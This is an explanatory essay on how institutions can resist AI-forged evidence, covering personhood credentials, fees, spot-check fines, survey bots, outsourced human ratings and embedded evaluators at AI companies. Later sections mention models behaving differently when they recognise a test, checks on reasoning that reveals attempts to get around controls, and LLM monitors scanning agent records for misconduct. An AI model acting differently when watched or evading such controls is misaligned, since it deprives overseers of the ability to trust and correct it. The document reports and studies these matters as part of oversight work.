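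Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, suggests that an organisation's readiness is now measured more by how easily it can change algorithms than by its faith in any one of them. Software can often be changed with an update, but hardware may not be. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the agency warned some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. This could happen to a camera with an old algorithm fixed in its sensor, and its signature would then no longer distinguish its photographs from fakes.

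## Identity credentials, fees and spot checks

A camera can digitally sign a photograph as it takes it, but typing a letter creates no comparable signature, and the typist may be copying from a chatbot. An institution that can't tell whether a letter is genuine can still check who is sending it, charge for sending it, or investigate a few senders and fine the ones who cheated. Each of these measures would make it expensive again to send 20,000 letters under invented names.

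### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check senders without learning their names. An issuer, such as a tax office, gives each person at most one digital credential. The holder can then prove to any website that they are a real person. Neither the websites nor the issuer can link the holder's activity across sites.

The design relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, as was the case in 2024. AI still can't pass as a person offline, but its inability to break modern cryptography has been less certain since Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their findings in December 2026. A new scheme would therefore need post-quantum methods.

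A resident who wants to comment anonymously on a proposed rule could first prove their identity to the tax office. Their phone creates a key pair, as it would for a passkey, and the office adds the public key to a list of valid keys. The office can check off the resident's tax number without recording which key is theirs.

When the resident comments, the phone sends the agency a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the agency that the sender holds the private key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry. The phone also sends a number called a nullifier:

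nullifier = H(private key, name of the service)

where H is a hash function, which nobody can practically run backwards. If the resident comments again, the phone produces the same nullifier and the agency can reject the second comment. On a dating site the same key produces a different nullifier, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same user.

A credential that contains no name lets the agency count people, but not verify the name typed under a comment. At South Coast, where three residents denied sending emails in their names, a credential would have forced the campaign to find 20,000 people, but those people could still have signed as their neighbours. To verify names too, an agency would have to give up anonymous comments.

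Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. But each person could then hold one credential from each issuer. If an agency accepted four issuers, 100 campaigners could pose as 400 people, but not as 20,000. In *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a separate study of what people want from such systems, some participants preferred a single issuer that everyone trusts, while others wanted to divide the power among several.

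### Europe's digital wallets

The European Union may soon have the largest base for such a scheme. By law, every member state must offer a free digital wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents such as an identity card or driving licence. Most countries will miss the deadline. *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported Romania's launch in early September, but two weeks later *EU digital wallet* (Euronews, 2026) counted only three countries that had delivered. *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (Daily Baltic, 2026) cites Latvian official Gatis Ozols as saying that practically no country would be ready in time. The European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

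Each wallet will hold identity data that the state issues once per person, but the wallet isn't yet a personhood credential. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes three problems. A wallet can withhold its owner's name, but websites can still recognise the same wallet by comparing the signed data it shows them. Users can delete a pseudonym and get a new one, so a website can't limit anyone to one account. Every organisation that queries wallets directly also has to register, which is a lot to ask of a small discussion forum. Zero-knowledge proofs would stop websites from matching the signed data, and one method takes under a second on a phone, but the EU's reference app doesn't enable it.

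Porcelli proposes a workaround in which one registered issuer checks the wallet and gives its owner a limited supply of tokens to spend on websites. The issuer signs each token blind, without seeing it. A toy version, in which every result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 33, shows how this is possible. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, an exponent only the issuer knows, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power.

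The phone picks 4 as its token and 8 as a secret. It calculates 4 × 8³ = 2,048, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 2. The issuer calculates 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 29. To remove its secret, the phone finds the number that leaves 29 when multiplied by 8 and divided by 33. That number is 16, since 8 × 16 = 128. A website that receives the token 4 with the signature 16 calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33, gets a remainder of 4 and accepts the token. The issuer saw only 2 and 29, so it can't recognise the token when the website receives it. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

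A state that ran the issuer would still learn who collects tokens and how often, although not where they use them. It could also cut people off by revoking their identity data, and their remaining tokens would work only until they expired. This power is why Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes proof of personhood as "constitutional infrastructure". A government could silence critics by stopping them from proving they were human, without needing to read their posts.

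The wallet also excludes people who live outside the EU or have no suitable phone. Worldwide, about 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find one especially hard to get or keep.

### Irises instead of documents

World verifies people without documents by photographing their irises with a device called an Orb. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), people still have to visit an Orb to get World's proof that they are human. World says it has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company now also offers its proof to banks.

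Nearly everyone has an iris, so World could include a refugee who doesn't qualify for a government wallet, provided there is an Orb within reach. But its check is harder than a bank's voice check, which compares a caller with one stored voiceprint. World has to compare a newcomer's iris with those of everyone already enrolled to establish that they haven't signed up before. If two different people matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, the 18 million comparisons for each newcomer would lead World to wrongly reject about 1.8% of new applicants. At one in a trillion, it would wrongly reject about 0.0018%.

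People can replace a stolen password but not an iris. World stores a numerical code instead of a picture of the iris, which reduces the damage a leak could do, but users still have to trust the Orb. Several governments have restricted World's data collection, and some later lifted the restrictions. When Adler and Hitzig wrote their paper, they worked at OpenAI for Sam Altman, who backs World. They disclose the connection and say they endorse no particular scheme.

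*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses a third method, pseudonym parties, which needs neither documents nor scans. People gather in many places at the same moment, and each receives one token. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once to collect a second token. However, people who are ill, at work or caring for a child may not be able to attend.

### People who rent out their credentials

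Someone who needs money may sell even a perfect credential. The best evidence of this comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that gave each verified person one account, one vote and an equal share of certain rewards. Every one to three weeks, all its users had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could keep up more than one account. Bots failed the puzzles throughout the period that *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers.

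Idena kept out bots, but operators began paying real people to solve the puzzles and hand over their account keys. The rewards were only $2 to $14 every few weeks. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and nearly half of the rewards. This account comes from Idena's founder, Nikulin, who had reason to present a more favorable one.

Idena had tried to prevent account sales by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller who kept a copy of the key could withdraw this money after the sale, which would destroy the account, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers. The rule worked against one-off sales but did much less against operators who kept paying the same people.

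A campaign can already recruit such people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found tasks involving credential fraud and impersonation on a marketplace where AI agents can hire humans. The median pay for all tasks was $25. Hiring 20,000 people would cost $500,000 at that rate, or $40,000 at Idena's lower figure of $2. The AI-written text for the same 20,000 emails would cost less than $100. The campaign would also need all 20,000 people to keep quiet, so a personhood credential restores some of the risk of exposure that AI had removed.

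Holders can also lend their credentials to an AI system. Adler and colleagues accept that someone might hand a verified dating profile to an AI to run a romance scam, but note that the scammer would have one profile instead of thousands. They warn that without a limit on accounts, "authentication farms" would appear, where people verify one account after another for machines to use. Short expiry dates would help because the machine's operator would have to keep going back to the person.

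Some lending of credentials is legitimate. A disabled person may want an AI assistant to fill in forms for them, and Adler and colleagues suggest using the credential to show that the assistant acts for a real person. A website can then suspend that person if the assistant misbehaves, but it can't distinguish a helpful assistant from a rented account from the credential alone.

### Fees and computational postage

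An institution can also charge for each message without checking who sent it. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard problem before sending an email. One of their examples is a square root in the same kind of remainder arithmetic as the blind signature, which takes many multiplications to find but only one to check.

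Hashcash, a later system, has the sender's computer try one number after another until the hash of the message details and that number starts with enough zeros. If the hash must start with 20 binary zeros, this takes about a million attempts on average, while the recipient can check the answer by computing one hash. At a million attempts a second, a person sending one email would barely notice the wait, but a spammer sending 20,000 would keep one computer busy for nearly six hours.

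Six hours of computing costs very little, though. If a campaign can rent a computer for 5 cents an hour, a puzzle has to run for 20 hours to cost the campaign a dollar. A resident whose phone is a quarter as fast would wait more than three days to send one comment. Email services never widely adopted the idea. According to a lesson on Nakamoto, a cryptocurrency site, the large email providers controlled most spam with machine learning and records of senders' behaviour.

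A monetary fee at least costs everyone the same. At $1 a message, 20,000 messages would cost $20,000, which an industry lobby could pay as easily as it could pay for robot-written letters. In the net neutrality case, the college student would have owed $7.7 million. The broadband companies' campaign would have paid $8.5 million on top of the $4.2 million it spent, a large increase but perhaps one the companies would have accepted.

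The fee may also deter the wrong people. One comment rarely changes a rule, so a resident with a real objection may not think it is worth a dollar, especially if they resent paying to address their own government. A campaign can weigh the total price of its comments against their combined effect. Adler and colleagues reject fees for similar reasons, arguing that fees burden poorer users most and don't stop the most profitable abuse. Most ways of paying online also reveal who paid.

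A refundable deposit is gentler than a fee. A resident might pay $20 with their comment and get it back a month later, unless a check showed that the comment was fake. If the agency checked one comment in 20 and made no mistakes, each fake would cost its sender $1 on average, while honest people would lose nothing. A campaign sending 20,000 fakes would also have to put up $400,000 for the month. But some residents don't have $20 to spare, and others may not trust an agency they are criticising to return it. The agency would need clear rules and an independent appeals process.

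A limit of one comment per person costs honest people nothing and is the same for rich and poor. It works only if the agency can recognise repeat commenters, which usually requires a credential. A limit per email address is nearly useless because anyone can open more accounts.

### Spot checks with fines

Tax offices don't audit every return. They audit some and fine the people who cheated. Fines of this kind supply the expected penalty in the forger's sum, and they deter a fake if

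a × F > g

where *a* is the chance that the institution audits it, *F* is the fine and *g* is what the sender gains from the fake after paying to produce it.

If a fake comment is worth $5 to a campaign and the agency audits one in 50, the fine has to be more than $250 to deter faking. For 20,000 comments, the agency would make 400 checks, which would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 5,000 hours to check everyone. If all the comments were fake, 400 fines of $250 would come to $100,000, exactly what the campaign gained.

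This assumes that every audit of a fake produces proof. If only half do, the fine has to double. At South Coast, staff heard back from five of the 172 people they contacted. If audits succeeded that rarely, the fine would have to rise to about $8,600 per comment. A second-channel check that reached more people would allow a smaller fine.

The formula fails when the institution can't collect the fine. If the agency could identify and collect from only one caught sender in 100, the $250 fine would have to be $25,000. For an anonymous sender using a disposable account, or one in a country that won't cooperate, the chance of collecting may be close to zero, and then no fine is large enough. A deposit avoids this problem because the agency already holds the money.

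Large fines also make mistakes more serious. If one audit in 100 wrongly found an honest comment to be fake, an honest resident would lose only 5 cents on average under the $250 fine. But the whole loss would fall on a few people, some of whom had forgotten clicking a campaign's form. Fining the firm that ran the campaign, and requiring it to keep proof of each person's consent, would be fairer. A firm with an office and regular clients is also much easier to find than the sender of one email.

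Spot checks suit universities better, because they know their students and can penalize them. Suppose a student can save 20 hours by having AI write an essay, but faces 250 hours of extra work to repeat the module if caught. If the university holds oral examinations on one essay in ten, chosen at random, and the examinations always expose students who can't explain their work, the expected penalty is 25 hours, so the student would do better to write the essay. Employers can similarly check a few claims in each application, but an applicant who fails the check loses only the chance of that job.

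### How the three compare

| | Personhood credential | Fee of $1 | Spot checks with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to honest senders | Enrolment, then little | $1 each time | Time, if chosen for a check |
| Cost to the institution | Software, and a reliable issuer | Handling payments | Staff time for each check |
| Privacy | Strong if nobody can link its uses | Payment usually reveals the sender | Auditor needs contact details |
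| People it may exclude | Those without documents, a phone or an Orb nearby | Those without spare money or a bank card | Those who fear a wrongful fine |
| Organised money | Has to recruit or rent real people | Can usually pay | Can hide behind anonymous or foreign senders |

Identity credentials work best against well-funded campaigns, but they need an issuer that people trust and can reach. Fees are the easiest to introduce but the least effective against such campaigns. Spot checks need no new technology, but they work only if the checker can find the sender afterwards.

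Identity credentials, fees and spot checks don't establish that the sender wrote the text or believes it. An employee might use their own credential to send a comment that their boss asked for and a chatbot wrote. They could pay the dollar themselves and truthfully tell an auditor who called that they had sent the comment. Porcelli makes the same point about websites that carry a proof of personhood, since a machine may have written every page. Authorship and belief matter little to an agency if the comment reveals a real fault in a safety test. But a teacher or an employer wants to know what the sender can do, which the credential doesn't show. A supervised exam or an in-person interview gives better evidence.

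## Oversight of AI companies and AI systems

Officials who oversee AI rely on much the same kinds of evidence as banks and universities. They read comments on proposed rules, safety reports that companies write about their own models, and accounts from insiders. Legislators cite opinion surveys, and the companies use ratings from paid workers to train and test their systems. All of this used to take somebody's time to produce. Generative AI can now imitate it quickly, and some of the resulting failures have already happened, while others are only plausible.

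| Evidence | Documented | Only plausible so far |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations on AI rules | False names in consultations on other subjects | A forged campaign about an AI rule |
| Incident and whistleblower reports | Worthless AI-written reports of software flaws | A similar flood of AI incident reports; forged leaks |
| Opinion surveys | An AI respondent that passes standard checks; participants who admit using AI | A deliberately rigged poll about AI |
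| Human ratings | Paid workers who have AI do their tasks | A model made less safe by such ratings |
| Company safety reports | Invented references in a consultant's report to a government | A safety argument with little work behind it |

### Consultations, incidents and leaks

The British government's consultation on copyright and AI drew about 11,500 responses. In December 2025 the government reported that 88% of those who answered online wanted AI companies to license all the work they train on, while 3% backed the option ministers had preferred. Nothing suggests that these responses were forged, and musicians whose income is at risk have good reason to reply. But a published percentage is as easy to inflate as the email totals at South Coast, and both sides have a lot of money at stake.

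California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which must also accept reports from the public. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance worldwide.

AI-written junk can burden an open reporting channel, as it did for curl, a free program that transfers data between computers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in mid-2025 that about a fifth of the security reports the project received were AI-written junk, and that only about one in 20 of that year's reports described a real flaw. A false report takes minutes to generate and can occupy several volunteers for hours. The project stopped paying for valid reports in early 2026. California's emergency office doesn't offer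 the payments that attracted most of curl's junk, but a prankster or a rival company could still send it false reports.

A forger could also fabricate a leaked memo, and a company could dismiss a real one as AI-made. To verify a memo, an official can ask for the original file, confirm that the source worked at the company and look for a second insider. These checks burden genuine whistleblowers more than most other honest people, because each one raises the risk that the employer will identify them.

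Current complaints about incident reporting concern secrecy. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies cited that summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts, and wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits but did not allege that anyone had forged a report.

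### Surveys that software can answer

A random survey measures opinion better than a count of emails, but only if people answer it. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether researchers can still assume that people do. Westwood built a program that gives a language model an invented person's age, education and politics. The program records the model's earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also pauses as if reading and makes occasional typing mistakes.

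The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When given tasks that are easy for a machine but nearly impossible for a person, it usually responded as if it couldn't do them. Running it cost about five cents per survey, while a human participant typically earns about $1.50. Someone could therefore make money by running such a program without caring what the survey was about.

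Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election, because the race was so close. If 1,500 people split 51% to 49%, the leader is ahead by 30 people, and 31 false responses reverse the result. Polls on AI can be much more lopsided. If 70% of the 1,500 wanted AI development to slow down, a forger would need 601 false responses to reverse the result, though far fewer would shift it by a few points. Legislators see such polls. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) link to a poll, commissioned by their own publication, in which voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

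Westwood's experiment shows what such a program can do, but not how many are already answering surveys. There is better evidence on people who use AI to help them answer. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, found that 34% of participants from a popular research platform admitted using a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Some had probably used it only to tidy up their English.

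Pollsters can keep most bots out by writing to randomly chosen home addresses instead of letting volunteers sign up, because a forger can't then enrol a thousand invented people. Recruiting by mail costs more and takes longer, and someone who receives an invitation can still have AI fill in the form.

### Raters who pass the work on

To train a chatbot, companies pay people to read two replies to the same question and choose the better one. They then adjust the model so it produces more replies like the ones people chose. Similar ratings are used to test finished models, including for harmful answers.

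Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to summarise text, and estimated in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* that about 30% used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half. The data are from 2023, when fewer people used AI, so the share may now be higher. But workers have less reason to cheat when choosing between two replies, which takes one click, than when writing a summary.

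Some evidence also comes from the companies' suppliers. Inc. magazine reported in 2025 that internal records at Scale AI, which supplied training data to Google, described contractors submitting gibberish and text from ChatGPT. Scale AI said its safeguards removed such work before customers received it.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a reply that admits uncertainty to one that sounds confident, but a language model asked to judge would choose it only 30% of the time. If a third of the raters secretly let that model answer for them, the reply that admits uncertainty gets two thirds of 60% plus a third of 30%, or 50%. The company would conclude that people have no preference. No one has traced a fault in a released model to this cause. Companies also use AI raters openly, but then they know the ratings come from AI and can compare them with a smaller set of human ratings.

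### What a long safety report used to show

In a safety report, an AI company explains why it believes its model won't cause a catastrophe. It lists the ways the model could do serious harm and describes the tests and safeguards for each. An official who received 200 orderly pages could once infer that several people had spent weeks on the problem. The threats in an early chapter had to match the tests in a later one, and a writer who hadn't thought about them would have struggled to keep such a long argument consistent.

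A language model can now draft a report from a folder of test results in an afternoon, including the threats, objections and replies. The company may well have done the thinking itself and used AI only to write it up, but the report's length and order no longer help an official distinguish that company from one that did very little.

The clearest documented case comes from outside AI oversight. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a welfare compliance system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had found that the report cited works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a language model. The department said the recommendations still stood, which may be true, but its officials had accepted the report without noticing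 the errors.

Random checks would help officials catch false claims in safety reports. If five of a report's 100 factual claims are false, an official who checks 20 at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, and a report can be free of false statements even if nobody thought hard about it.

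METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and needed much more than the published text. To review the February 2026 report's section on AI automating research, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The questions served some of the same purpose as a student's oral examination. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report afterwards.

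A report can also mislead without any forgery. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An AI detector would not have helped, because the problem was what the public version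 left out.

### Choosing between 92 pairs of proposals

Officials might hope to use AI to judge how good a safety plan is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair the two scores differ by at least two points.

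The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Chance could explain the results of almost all the models tested. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

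Before the discussion, two human researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and the removal of low-confidence choices, then to 77% when only pairs with a wide gap in scores were kept. One model had written every proposal, so readers could infer little from the quality of the prose. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from misreading the text. They didn't test proposals written by people, so the low agreement may have nothing to do with AI writing. The score also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research will succeed.

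The most important questions in safety reports, such as whether the company has thought of the right threats, are also matters of judgement. So an official who asks a model which of two safety plans is sounder should not put much weight on the answer.

### From documents to access

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators inside the company can read this material and report what they find. Neither company presented the change as a response to forged or AI-written documents.

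Six METR staff now have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

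In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-level access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four assessors, but they work under narrower terms. Two of them, the nonprofit Transluce and the evaluation company Apollo Research, have published their conditions in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
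|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people; Anthropic promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company may have removed | Material in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
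| Other limits on publishing | Can't reveal redacted content | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| May describe the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limit on internal-only models may be the most important in the table, because a company can use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

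Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and the work valuable, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that both AI companies, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

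METR's first large assessment at Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For this assessment, which METR started in August, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than the one it announced in October.

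A reader of that assessment can't check the central finding and has to decide whether to trust METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

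METR took no payment from Anthropic. It also publicly disagreed with the company about the warning threshold, and a captive reviewer would probably have avoided doing that. This is decent evidence that METR has been independent so far. The objection about authority still stands, because nobody knows what either side would do if METR found something that threatened a major release.

Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, said Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). One reason is that a model's good behaviour in a test can be misleading. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models behave differently when they show signs of recognising a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's new assessment,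 which therefore also covers how models behave in everyday use inside the company and whether their written reasoning would reveal an attempt to get around controls.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would give inspectors powers that a company couldn't withdraw. Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), followed by a discussion draft. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

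Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, mostly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. They don't mention forged or AI-written reports as a motive.

The draft has one Republican backer and is far from becoming law. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not start work until the middle of 2028. The government would also have to recruit people who understand these models, and the companies can pay them far more. Meanwhile, the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors.

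### When AI helps the overseer

AI also lets a small team examine far more than it could before. METR used its free AI access from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. At curl, a few months after complaining about the junk, Stenberg received a long list of possible flaws that a researcher, Joshua Rogers, had found with AI tools. The list led to dozens of fixes.

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 records of what a company's AI agents did, and 50 of them contain serious misconduct. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. If a language model correctly flags 80% of the bad records and wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff have about 1,040 to read. They can do that in under 90 hours and will find 40 cases. Reading 1,040 records chosen at random would most likely turn up one case or none.

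An evaluator can use AI to search an AI company's records because a person can quickly confirm each record it flags. But the evaluator needs all the records. A company that chooses which ones to hand over can leave out the worst. An official who has only the published report can use AI to look for contradictions with last year's report or the company's other statements, but the company can run the same check before publishing.

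The evaluator's software may also come from the company under review. A model could share the blind spots of the closely related model whose records it reads, so it would be safer to use models from several developers and have people read a random sample of the records the models don't flag. Transluce will be able to use some of its own tools at OpenAI. A regulator with ten staff could do much of this if the law entitled it to the records. Without the records, better software would not have helped anyone outside Anthropic work out the 1.97, because the figures behind it were only in the private report.
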